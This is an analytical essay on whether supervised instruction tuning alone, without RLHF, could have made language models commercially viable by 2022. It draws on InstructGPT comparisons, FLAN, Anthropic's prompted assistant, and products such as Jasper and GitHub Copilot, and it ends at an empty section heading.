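# Would instruction tuning alone have made language models marketable without RLHF?

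## What the claim says and what would test it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare several answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model so that the second model scores its answers highly. OpenAI published the best-known version in early 2022 and used it later that year for ChatGPT, the chatbot that made language models a consumer product. Many people credit RLHF with ChatGPT's success. Lambert (2025), a researcher who built an RLHF team soon after ChatGPT came out, calls it the technique that made the launch such a success in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some critics also blame RLHF for speeding up the race between AI companies.

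The opposing claim is that a simpler method, instruction tuning, would have turned the same models into commercial products at about the same time. Instruction tuning trains a model to reproduce good answers to a collection of instructions. Nobody can rerun 2022 without RLHF, so the claim has to be judged on indirect evidence, such as what companies sold before they used RLHF and how much worse their models were when they left it out. How well this evidence tests the claim depends on what "instruction tuning alone" includes and what a model has to do to count as marketable, neither of which is defined in the claim.

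### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

A base model has learned only to predict the next piece of text, so it may continue an instruction instead of following it. OpenAI gave an example when it announced its tuned models in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). Told to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3, the company's 2020 base model, produced more instructions of the same sort: explain gravity to a six-year-old, then relativity, then the big bang, then evolution. This is a reasonable prediction, since a line like that could easily come from a list of exercises, but it is useless as a reply. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios for *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is a very different job from doing what the user wants.

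GPT-3 may have had the necessary knowledge despite the failure. OpenAI suggested that its tuning "unlocks" abilities the base model already had, since the tuning used less than 2% of the computing power and data used in the original training. If so, the dispute is about which method reliably draws out those abilities with the fewest resources.

Prompting is the method that takes the fewest resources. The user words the input so that a good answer becomes the most likely continuation, for example by putting a few questions with their answers before the real question. The model doesn't change. Prompting well takes some effort. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's tuned InstructGPT models, mentions that two authors each spent an hour with GPT-3, competing to find the best general-purpose opening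 text.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the model. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to reproduce them by minimising

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{demo}}}\left[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\phi(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the answer someone wrote for it, and $D_{\text{demo}}$ is the collection of such pairs. The answer is made of tokens (words or parts of words), where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. $\pi_\phi$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\phi$, assigns to $y_t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the collection. The loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the written answer. Lambert points out that this is the same loss as in the original training. The data differ, and developers count only the answer's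 tokens in the loss, so the model learns to reply to prompts rather than write them. Instruction tuning is SFT on instructions and answers.

RLHF usually starts from a model that has already gone through SFT, and it needs a further ingredient, a reward model. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs with a winner and a loser. They then trained a model to give each answer a single number, using a loss that for one pair at a time comes to

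$$L_{\text{RM}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

$D$ is the set of human comparisons, $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score that a reward model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between the two scores into the probability that a person would prefer $y_w$. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If $y_w$ scores two points higher, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss.

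In the last step the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (OpenAI used one called PPO, which limits how far the model can move in one update) adjusts the language model to maximise

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{RL}},\; y\sim \pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

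$D_{\text{RL}}$ is the set of prompts, $\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi$ is the model in training and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the fixed SFT model it started from. The first term is the reward model's score, and the second is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting away from the SFT model. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the SFT model loses about $2.3\beta$. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human taste, and optimizing its score without limit will produce answers that score well but read badly. The main InstructGPT models had a third term, which rewarded predicting ordinary text so that their performance on standard language tests would drop less.

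### Copying answers and scoring them

SFT and RLHF both make some answers more likely, but Yang's *Lecture 7*, from a Stanford course on language processing, gives two reasons why SFT falls short. First, many requests have no single right answer, yet SFT treats the one in the data as the target. Yang's example is a request for a story about a dog and her pet grasshopper. Second, SFT penalizes all wrong tokens equally. If the written answer calls *Avatar* a fantasy TV show, a model that leans towards "adventure" is penalized as much as one that leans equally far towards "musical", though only "musical" would mislead a reader.

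RLHF trains a model on whole answers that it wrote itself. In the simplest form of the algorithm, as Yang sets it out, each update moves the parameters in the direction that makes a sampled answer more probable, multiplied by that answer's reward, so a negative reward makes the answer less probable. SFT is the special case in which people write the answers and every answer has a weight of one. SFT also lowers the probability of bad answers, because probabilities have to sum to one, but it can't single out a particular bad habit. If a model has a failing that no human writer would think to demonstrate, such as answering a question with more questions, that failing turns up in the samples under RLHF and gets a low score.

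There is a limit to what this can achieve. Yang also gives the exact solution of the RLHF objective, the model that perfect training would reach:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_\theta(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the SFT model gives a mediocre answer nine times in ten and a good one the tenth time, the good one scores three points higher, and $\beta$ is 1. After ideal training the good answer comes up 69% of the time. An answer that the SFT model would never give stays at zero. So in theory RLHF reshuffles answers that were already within reach, which is encouraging for anyone who thinks another method could have brought them out. It is less encouraging for someone who wanted to sell the SFT model as it stood, since nine customers in ten would have got the mediocre answer.

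Lambert thinks the practical difference is large. In his account, instruction tuning teaches the question-and-answer format, while RLHF teaches tone and subtler preferences and generalizes better to new kinds of request. He recalls that after ChatGPT many companies doubted they needed RLHF and "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" became a common phrase, but he says the evidence has since gone against that view. However, he makes this point about projects "where absolute performance matters", and he grants that RLHF takes more computing, data and time. The claim considered here is weaker than the one he rejects, because a product can sell without being the best possible model.

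### What "instruction tuning alone" can mean

On the strictest reading, the developer has only demonstrations, which are answers written by people, and nobody judges what the model produces. According to Ouyang and colleagues, the earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's API (the paid interface through which developers send text to a model) had learned from demonstrations alone. OpenAI dates the deployment of an earlier version to January 2021. Pure cases are hard to find. When Ouyang and colleagues trained SFT models to compare with RLHF, they used the reward model to choose which finished version to keep, so preference data had some influence on the result.

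A looser reading of the claim excludes only the reinforcement learning and still lets people judge answers. In rated-sample tuning, the model writes answers, people rate them, and the developer runs ordinary SFT on those with high ratings. OpenAI called its version FeedME. In *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, Scale, the company that supplied OpenAI with human feedback, describes davinci-002 as a model of this type, trained on demonstrations and highly scored samples. It describes davinci-003, which OpenAI released on 28 November 2022, as a true RLHF model. In the update rule above, rated-sample tuning gives good answers a weight of one and all others a weight of zero, so no answer gets a negative weight.

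Other methods are similar. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), people criticise an answer in words, the model writes several revisions, a scoring function picks the one that best incorporates the criticism, and SFT trains the model on it. *Lecture 2* of the course accompanying Lambert's *RLHF Book* covers rejection sampling, in which a reward model's scores determine which answers enter the training data.

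Whether any of this counts as doing without RLHF depends on which part of RLHF made the models marketable. If it was the reinforcement learning, rated-sample tuning is a real substitute, and OpenAI was selling models trained that way before ChatGPT. If it was the human judgments, rated-sample tuning already includes what the claim says was unnecessary. Lambert's terminology fits the second view, since he lists rejection sampling as the most basic RLHF technique. People who agree on the facts about davinci-002 can therefore still disagree about whether it supports the claim.

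Distillation, which is SFT on answers from another, usually stronger model (the teacher), produces the most impressive results but is the weakest evidence for the claim. The instruction-tuning stage of Tülu 3, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million examples, which Lambert says came largely from models such as GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. He also lists Meta's Llama 3 among the models whose developers used RLHF. A model trained on such a teacher's answers inherits some of the effects of the teacher's RLHF. Without RLHF, developers could still have used distillation, but only from teachers shaped by prompting or demonstrations. Results from distilled models show that SFT can cheaply pass on an assistant's behaviour once an assistant exists, but they don't show how developers would have built the first one without RLHF.

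### What "marketable" can mean

The lowest standard for marketability is a tool or interface that developers pay for. OpenAI had met it by January 2022, when Fortune (2022) described the API as the company's sole commercial product, open to its own paying customers and to those of Microsoft's Azure cloud. Developers can tolerate a model that needs careful prompting, because they can revise a prompt until it works and then reuse it. They also used the API mostly for things other than chat. Of the API prompts that Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort by use, 45.6% asked for generated text and only 8.4% were chat.

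A general assistant that the public pays for is harder to sell, because its users type a bare request and judge whatever comes back. In a Scale test with four worked examples in the prompt, davinci-002 sorted 91.6% of 250 Yelp reviews correctly and davinci-003 sorted 87.2%. With no examples, Scale found davinci-003 more than 30% more accurate than davinci-002, and about as accurate as davinci-002 had been with examples. A developer could have got the same work out of the older model by writing a better prompt, but a member of the public would have noticed a big improvement. In this case, RLHF seems to have been worth more to the public than to developers. The test covered only one small task, though, and was run by a company with a stake in human feedback, and OpenAI may have changed more than the training method between the two models.

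For a mass-market product that carries a large company's name, the worst answers matter more than the average one, because a single offensive or invented reply can end up in the news. In early 2022 OpenAI handled part of that risk outside the model by reviewing customers' applications before they went live, filtering content and monitoring for misuse. Filters and monitoring can scale to millions of users, but reviewing each use in advance can't, so training has to prevent more of the bad answers. RLHF's ability to make bad answers less likely should therefore matter most for this kind of product.

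The answer can vary with both the training method and the market. Training on demonstrations might be enough for a developer's tool but still leave a bank or a search company unwilling to release the model under its own name. Much of the evidence consists of win rates, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one model's answer to another's. If judges choose the RLHF model's answer seven times in ten, RLHF made the answers better, but that doesn't show whether someone who had never seen the better model would have refused to pay for the other one. Sales and repeat use are more direct evidence of that.

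Timing matters as much as quality. If the best substitute would have taken a product over one of these bars $d$ months later than RLHF did, then RLHF brought that product forward by $d$ months, where $d$ is zero if the substitute was already good enough. The relevant substitute is the best one researchers would have found if RLHF had been unavailable, and they would have been looking hard. The paper on language feedback dates from April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. But a weaker assistant launched on the same day might have attracted fewer users and less money. The acceleration effect, meaning how much earlier AI investment or capability arrived because RLHF existed, could therefore be substantial even if $d$ is zero.

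## 2020 to 2022: products built on prompting and the first instruction tuning

OpenAI's first commercial product was access to a base model. The company opened its API on 11 June 2020, nineteen months before announcing the InstructGPT models. OpenAI (2020) described a "text in, text out" service in which a developer sent some text and got back a continuation meant to match its pattern. The models came from the GPT-3 family, and developers "programmed" them by putting a few examples of the task in the prompt. From the start, OpenAI also offered to train a model on a customer's own examples or on feedback from users and labelers. But when the company reported on the API's progress nine months after the launch, it wrote about prompts and didn't mention feedback training.

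### What developers built on GPT-3

OpenAI named revenue as one of its reasons for selling access to its API. The API began, however, as a free two-month private beta, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). In September, OpenAI (2020) reported tens of thousands of requests for access and announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products. In March 2021, OpenAI reported more than 300 apps, tens of thousands of developers and an average of 4.5 billion generated words a day in *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021).

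These applications did fairly specific jobs. Viable summarised customer feedback from surveys and help-desk tickets. Fable Studio wrote dialogue for a character in a virtual-reality story. Algolia, a search company, used GPT-3 to find the passage in a client's documents that answered a question. It tested the system on 2.1 million news articles and reported that it had precision of at least 91% and answered complex questions correctly four times as often as BERT, an older Google language model. These are customers' own results in a promotional post. None of the totals is a revenue figure, so an app on OpenAI's list may have had no paying users.

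OpenAI put much of its own effort into making prompts easier to produce, which let developers do a lot without training a model. One new API feature searched a customer's documents for relevant passages and added them to the prompt before GPT-3 wrote its answer. Another classified text by adding the most similar labelled examples to the prompt. OpenAI said this method often performed as well as the best models fine-tuned for the task. OpenAI also offered a library of starter prompts for dozens of uses, such as correcting grammar.

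Some of these customers may not have been using the base model by then, because OpenAI had deployed an early InstructGPT model in January. Its first instruction-following model was called davinci-instruct-beta on the API. The March 2021 totals cover "GPT-3" without separating base and tuned models. This distinction matters for whether prompting alone was enough, but it hardly affects the claim about RLHF, because the early tuned models had no preference training.

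### Jasper and the copywriting tools

Jasper, which writes marketing copy, provides better evidence because there are estimates of what its customers paid. Its founders laid off half the team of an earlier startup in October 2020 and began exploring GPT-3 the same month, according to Contrary Research, a firm that profiles private companies. Cromwell reports in *Hay Bales, Head Starts, and Hard Calls* that a single webinar brought in $44,000 of advance sales before the product existed. The article appeared on a site run by HubSpot, whose venture arm invested in Jasper. The first version of the product came out in January 2021 and used templates to help customers write Facebook and Google ads.

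According to the research firms Contrary Research and Sacra, Jasper had $42.5 million in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2021. Annual recurring revenue is what current subscriptions would bring in over a full year, so it overstates what a fast-growing company has collected. Sacra's *Jasper* puts the growth at 30% a month. If Jasper grew at that rate all year and ended it at $42.5 million, it took in about $15 million during 2021. That is still a lot for a first year, and all of it came before OpenAI announced its preference-trained models.

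Rogenmoser (2022), in *Jasper Announces $125M Series A Funding Round, Bringing Total Valuation to $1.5B*, reported more than 70,000 paying subscribers in October 2022. By December, Jasper (2022) claimed close to 100,000 paying customers and recurring revenue that had more than doubled over the year. Doubling from $42.5 million would give at least $85 million, somewhat above the $75 million Sacra expected. On either figure, the average customer was paying roughly $70 to $90 a month. The $1.5 billion valuation was about twenty times the recurring revenue, so it mostly reflects what investors expected to happen later.

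The model behind Jasper's product in 2022 is harder to identify. The Decoder's *AI content platform Jasper.ai raises $125 million* names GPT-3 and an image model, but people used the name GPT-3 loosely that year. OpenAI's tuned models had become the API's default in January, and Scale called davinci-003, an RLHF model, the "newest GPT-3 model" when it came out in November. Jasper could have switched to a tuned model at any point without outsiders noticing. Its 2021 revenue is therefore good evidence that people would pay for text from a model without preference training, but its 2022 growth is compatible with either view.

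Jasper also had competitors renting the same models. Copy.ai built five trial products on GPT-3 before its copywriting tool caught on, and Sacra estimates that its recurring revenue grew from $2 million to $10 million in 14 months. Sacra attributes Jasper's lead to paid advertising and an existing community of marketers from the founders' previous startup. If so, Jasper was ahead because it had better access to customers, not because of model quality.

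### GitHub Copilot and Codex

GitHub Copilot suggests code inside a programmer's editor. GitHub, a Microsoft company, released a free preview in June 2021 and began selling the product a year later for $10 a month or $100 a year (GitHub, 2022). The company said that more than 1.2 million developers had used the preview, and that in files where Copilot was switched on, it was writing nearly 40% of the code in popular languages such as Python.

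Codex, the underlying model, was trained only to predict the next token. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters and continued training them on 159 GB of Python files from public GitHub repositories, for 100 billion tokens in total. Nobody wrote instructions and answers for Codex or ranked its output, so it was in effect a base model for code. Starting from a GPT model made training converge faster but didn't improve the final result over starting from scratch.

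To test Codex, Chen and colleagues wrote 164 programming problems, each with a description of the function wanted and unit tests, short programs that check whether the code gives the right results. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, while a GPT-3 model of the same size solved none. Supervised fine-tuning on standalone functions known to be correct then raised the Codex score to 37.7%, again without preference data.

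Codex did much better when it had several attempts. Chen and colleagues generated $n = 200$ samples per problem, counted the $c$ samples that passed the tests, and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts would be correct:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ samples drawn at random are all wrong. With 10 samples of which 2 are correct, one attempt succeeds 20% of the time and three attempts succeed 53% of the time. Over the whole test, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100. The problems varied widely in difficulty. Codex had a 90% chance of correctly writing a function that adds one to every number in a list, and a 0.5% chance of writing one that undoes a simple scrambling of letters.

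A success rate below one in three was still higher than that of existing products. The largest free model from Tabnine, which Chen and colleagues call a leading code-completion system, solved 2.6% of the same problems.

Copilot itself ran on a separate production version of Codex, which may have had a different training history. Microsoft (2022) said on its July earnings call that more than 400,000 people had subscribed to Copilot in the first month, but many may not have been paying yet. New subscribers could have a free 60-day trial, according to SiliconANGLE's *GitHub’s AI-powered developer assistant Copilot is now available to all programmers* (2022), and no trial could have ended by the time of the call. GitHub (2022) also let people from the preview continue without paying until 22 August. If all 400,000 had stayed on at $10 a month, GitHub would have earned $48 million a year, about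 as much as Jasper. Microsoft later counted 1.3 million paid subscribers in the last quarter of 2023, but by then ChatGPT had been out for a year and had changed what programmers expected. Still, a very large number of developers certainly used Copilot heavily before ChatGPT, and GitHub thought it good enough to charge for.

### Existing datasets rewritten as instructions

While these companies were selling prompts and templates, researchers were working on models that would need neither. Instruction tuning got its name from FLAN, a Google model from September 2021. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) used 62 public datasets, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative and sentences with their translations. These already contained correct answers, so nobody had to write new ones. The researchers wrote ten templates for each dataset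 to turn its entries into instructions. A review became a question about whether the reviewer liked the film. Up to three templates per dataset reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review. They then fine-tuned a base model of 137 billion parameters, the one underneath Google's LaMDA chatbot, on a mixture of all the datasets. The fine-tuning took about 60 hours on 128 processor cores and used fewer than 2% as many training steps as the original training.

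Wei and colleagues tested whether a model would follow instructions for types of task left out of its instruction tuning. They sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and trained a separate model for each cluster they wanted to test, leaving out every dataset in it. For example, the model they tested on translation was instruction-tuned without any translation data. This is stricter than holding out a single dataset, because training on one translation dataset would improve a model's results on another.

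With no examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. The effect of the tuning is clearest in Wei and colleagues' translation results, given as BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation's wording matches a human one on a scale up to 100. For scores marked "with examples" in the table, the base model had five examples and GPT-3 had 64.

| | Base model, no examples | Base model, with examples | FLAN, no examples | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, with examples |
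|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 | 21.2 | 39.2 |
| German to English | 20.8 | 36.8 | 38.9 | 27.2 | 40.6 |
| English to French | 11.2 | 31.5 | 32.9 | 25.2 | 32.6 |
| English to Romanian | 3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 | 14.1 | 21.0 |

The base model could translate French quite well, but only when the prompt included a few example translations. FLAN did about as well from the instruction alone. In three of the four rows, instruction tuning replaced the examples that a skilled user would have put in the prompt, and in the Romanian row it partly replaced them. The public stood to gain most from this because they type requests without examples.

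To test how much of the gain came from practising many tasks alone, Wei and colleagues also trained versions on the same data without the instructions. These did substantially worse on new tasks. Adding more clusters of tasks generally helped, and the improvement hadn't levelled off at seven clusters, the most they tried.

However, instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the training tasks may have used up the small models' capacity. They also cite Sanh and colleagues, whose T0 model improved on unseen tasks after similar training with only 11 billion parameters, so size can't have been a hard limit. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun tasks written as sentences to complete, because the base model was already trained to complete text and instructions added little.

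FLAN's main weakness as a basis for a product was its data. The instructions were usually one sentence long, and the tasks came from academic tests, most of which have a short correct answer. A request for a difficult email to a landlord is quite different. In 2022, OpenAI tested models trained on the FLAN and T0 data on its own customers' prompts. Google's FLAN paper reports no comparable test.

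### An assistant made from a prompt

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI researchers, came closer to a general assistant in December 2021. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) took a base model of up to 52 billion parameters and put 14 invented conversations before whatever the user typed. In each conversation, a person asked for help and a polite, accurate assistant gave it. The model continued in the same way, so the user could talk to it as they would to a chatbot. The prompt was 4,600 words long, and two of the researchers had written it without much planning.

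The prompt affected behaviour as well as format. None of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the prompted model often avoided harmful behaviour, apparently because it had inferred the assistant's character from the examples. Askell and colleagues wrote about 200 pairs of answers to test whether a model could identify the more helpful, honest or harmless answer in each. The prompt improved the scores, especially for larger models. It made small models worse at programming and the two largest slightly better.

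A long prompt adds computation to every request and leaves less room for the conversation. These models could process 8,192 tokens at a time, and the 4,600-word prompt took up roughly 6,000 of them. Training directly on the 14 conversations would avoid both problems, but it teaches the model something slightly different. Askell and colleagues give the example of a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next, whereas a model fine-tuned on the list learns that such lists are common, but not that its next text should start with 64.

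Their solution, context distillation, trains a copy of the model to behave as if the prompt were there. It minimises

$$L_{\text{CD}}(\phi) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(X\mid C)\,\big\|\,\pi_\phi(X)\big)$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is ordinary text from a large collection, $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi_\phi$ is the copy in training. The original reads the prompt followed by the text and gives a probability for each possible next token. The copy reads only the text and has to match those probabilities. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the mismatch. If the original gives two possible tokens 80% and 20% and the copy gives them 50% each, the loss for that position is 0.19, and it falls to zero when the copy agrees exactly. Once training is over the prompt can go, and the user has the whole window back.

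This is distillation from a teacher that has had no RLHF. It needs no ratings and no written answers beyond the 14 conversations, so it fits even the strict reading of "instruction tuning alone". Anthropic published it eleven months before ChatGPT. The distilled model was nearly as good as the prompted one. When contractors talked to both and chose the more helpful and honest reply each time, they preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time.

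These tests can't show how good either version was in absolute terms. Askell and colleagues left out the unprompted base model because it was unlikely to keep to the format of a conversation, and they had no RLHF model to compare with. The contractors seemed to see no clear difference between the 13-billion and 52-billion models. Askell and colleagues attribute this to the contractors' light training and their incentive to finish quickly. Both problems also make the 53% less reassuring. They say their models "certainly do fabricate information" when people use them as general assistants. They expected prompting to have significant limitations, since a model that imitates an honest-sounding expert may still imply that it can book a flight.

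"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" compared models trained by imitation, as in SFT, with models trained on preferences. The preference-trained models were much better at recognising good answers when quality was a matter of degree, as with summaries. There was little difference when answers were simply right or wrong, as with code that is checked by tests. The comparison measured how well models judge answers, not how well they write them, but it suggests that a coding tool had less to gain from preference data than an assistant that writes prose. This fits with Copilot reaching the market on a model trained only to predict code. Jasper's sales fit less well, because the quality of advertising copy is also a matter of degree.

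### From narrow tools to a general assistant

Language models were marketable without preference training, if marketable means that developers and professionals will pay for them. Jasper's first year is enough to show this, and the API and Copilot make it unlikely that Jasper was an exception. Some kind of language-model industry could therefore exist without RLHF.

This argument may not extend to a general assistant, partly because these tools suited what base models already did. A base model can naturally continue a half-written program or an advertisement template with the product's name filled in, so Copilot's popularity is almost no evidence of how well a model handles a bare question. FLAN's poor results on sentence completion also indicate that instruction tuning is most useful when the user wants something other than a continuation.

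The people using these tools were also good at catching mistakes. A programmer can read the suggested code, run it, and discard it if it's wrong. A copywriter can ask for five headlines and use one. For these users, a model that succeeds 29% of the time is worth $10 a month because a bad suggestion wastes only a few seconds. But someone who asks an assistant about a medical symptom often can't tell a good answer from an invented one, and is unlikely to generate a hundred answers and test them all.

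No general chatbot built on GPT-3 had a big success between 2020 and 2022, but this is weak evidence that the models weren't good enough or that people wouldn't have wanted one, because OpenAI's rules made such a product hard to launch. When OpenAI reviewed proposed applications, it asked how open-ended each one was, and it considered tools that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt especially open to misuse. It preferred applications that limited topic and length and had a person check the output. A startup with an ad-writing template therefore had a much easier case to make than one with an empty text box.

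According to The Information, Jasper's chief executive, Rogenmoser, arranged a call with OpenAI's Sam Altman soon after ChatGPT launched, because the chatbot worked much like Jasper's core product and was free. Altman told him that he had thought of ChatGPT as more of an interface upgrade than a technological revolution. If he was right, much of what Jasper's customers had been paying for was help with wording requests, which they no longer needed once a model could take requests as they typed them. FLAN and Anthropic's prompted assistant had both made some progress towards that in 2021 without RLHF. But a free product would have worried Rogenmoser even if its answers had been slightly worse than Jasper's.

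## 2022: OpenAI's comparison of supervised tuning with RLHF

OpenAI's InstructGPT study is the most direct test of the claim about instruction tuning from before ChatGPT. In early 2022, Ouyang and colleagues tuned one base model with and without RLHF and had people compare the answers on prompts that customers had sent to the API. Before then, Anthropic had no RLHF model to compare with its prompted assistant, and Google's FLAN paper included no requests from paying customers.

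### How OpenAI trained and tested the models

OpenAI had few instructions to train on when the project began, because GPT-3's customers had learned to write text for the model to continue and didn't often send it plain requests. So OpenAI paid contractors to invent requests and write answers to them. It trained the first InstructGPT model on these by SFT alone and released it in beta in early 2021. Customers could try this model in the Playground, a web page for typing prompts into a model, where a notice warned them that OpenAI might train later models on their prompts.

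Those prompts made up most of the material for the RLHF stages. OpenAI removed near-duplicates, kept at most about 200 prompts per organization, and still had tens of thousands. So a model with no preference training had plenty of willing users in 2021, although the waitlist for the API had started with OpenAI's own employees.

About 40 contractors did the labeling. OpenAI hired them through Upwork and Scale after a screening test of how well they spotted sensitive content, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. Their work went into two datasets:

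- For SFT, they wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts.
- For the reward model, they ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. At four to nine answers per prompt, that makes somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before OpenAI dropped the ties.

Reinforcement learning used another set of about 31,000 prompts, and the language model generated about 256,000 answers, or about eight per prompt. The penalty for drifting from the SFT model was mild. With $\beta$ at 0.02, an answer that had become ten times as likely as under the SFT model lost less than 0.05 points of reward.

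OpenAI repeated the procedure for models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. It then tested them on about 3,200 prompts from customers whose data it had kept out of training. Labelers ranked the models' answers to each prompt and scored each answer from 1 to 7. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one person judge each comparison.

### What the labelers preferred

Labelers ranked the RLHF models best, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with a good opening prompt, and GPT-3 without one. The full procedure had a large enough effect that labelers preferred the smallest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters.

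The table gives the win rates of the largest InstructGPT model against five other models of the same size. Two of those are versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on the FLAN and T0 datasets. The margins of error are between two and four percentage points.

| Opponent | InstructGPT's win rate | Gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% | 301 |
| GPT-3 with an opening prompt | 71% | 156 |
| SFT model | 73.4% | 176 |
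| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN data | 78% | 220 |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 data | 79% | 230 |

The last column converts each win rate $p$ into the rating scale that chess players use:

$$\Delta = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A 73.4% win rate means odds of 0.734 to 0.266, or 2.76 to 1, which is equivalent to a lead of 176 Elo points. That is a clear advantage, but the SFT model still won more than a quarter of the comparisons.

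The win rates against InstructGPT fit badly with the order above. The SFT model won 26.6% of the time and the prompted GPT-3 won 29%, a tie given the margins of error. The SFT model came out ahead only when labelers compared the two directly. The prompt had taken two hours of work, while the SFT model had required about 13,000 written answers. The main benefit of training on those answers may have been convenience, since the user no longer needed the prompt.

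### Why the academic datasets did worse

The FLAN and T0 versions each had about a million training examples, far more than the SFT model, but won only 29.8% (FLAN) and 26.8% (T0) of their comparisons with it. On the 1-to-7 scores, they did about as well as GPT-3 with the opening prompt.

Ouyang and colleagues attribute this mainly to what customers wanted. Public datasets favour tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and answering questions, but those made up only about 18% of the prompts customers sent. About 57% asked for open-ended text or for ideas. A typical request was an advertisement for a product or a detailed reply to an email from a few bullet points. It is also hard to make public datasets as varied as what real users type. More data of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped, because the FLAN model's reward score stopped improving after about 400,000 examples.

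Ouyang and colleagues describe the FLAN and T0 models as "slightly worse" than the SFT model, which seems too mild. The T0 version's 26.8% win rate puts it about 175 Elo points behind the SFT model, while InstructGPT was 176 points ahead of it. By this measure, replacing academic examples with answers written for the purpose improved the model about as much as adding RLHF did afterwards. A company that tried instruction tuning in 2022 with only the public datasets would have got a disappointing assistant, and could easily have blamed the method for a problem caused by the examples.

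### Why the win rates don't add up

If Elo points measured a single quantity, the gaps would add up like distances along a road. The SFT model leads the FLAN model by 149 points and InstructGPT leads the SFT model by 176, so InstructGPT should lead the FLAN model by 325. In odds, that is

$$\frac{0.734}{0.266}\times\frac{0.702}{0.298} \approx 2.76 \times 2.36 \approx 6.5$$

which predicts a win rate of 87%. The labelers gave InstructGPT 78%. For T0 the prediction is 88% and the result was 79%. The margins of error don't quite explain this. Even if both of the FLAN inputs were at the low end of their ranges, the prediction would be 84%, and the top of the measured range is 82%.

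Disagreement between labelers could account for most of this discrepancy. Two of OpenAI's labelers picked the same answer 72.6% of the time. If each labeler in effect tossed a coin in a third of comparisons, independently of the others, and all labelers otherwise chose alike, two of them would agree 72% of the time. No model could then win more than about 83% of its comparisons, because it would lose half of the coin tosses. Without the coin tosses, InstructGPT would beat the SFT model 85% of the time, and the SFT model would beat the FLAN model 80% of the time. Together, these rates imply that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 96% of the time. Putting the coin tosses back lowers that prediction to 81%, which is within the margin of error.

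This model is simple, and real disagreements between labelers may reflect taste more than carelessness. If labelers were often guessing, an attentive customer would prefer the RLHF answer more than 73.4% of the time. If labelers had different tastes, customers would too, and 73.4% is about right. In either case, multiplying win rates from separate comparisons will exaggerate the gap between a weak model and a strong one.

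### Whether the SFT model was a fair opponent

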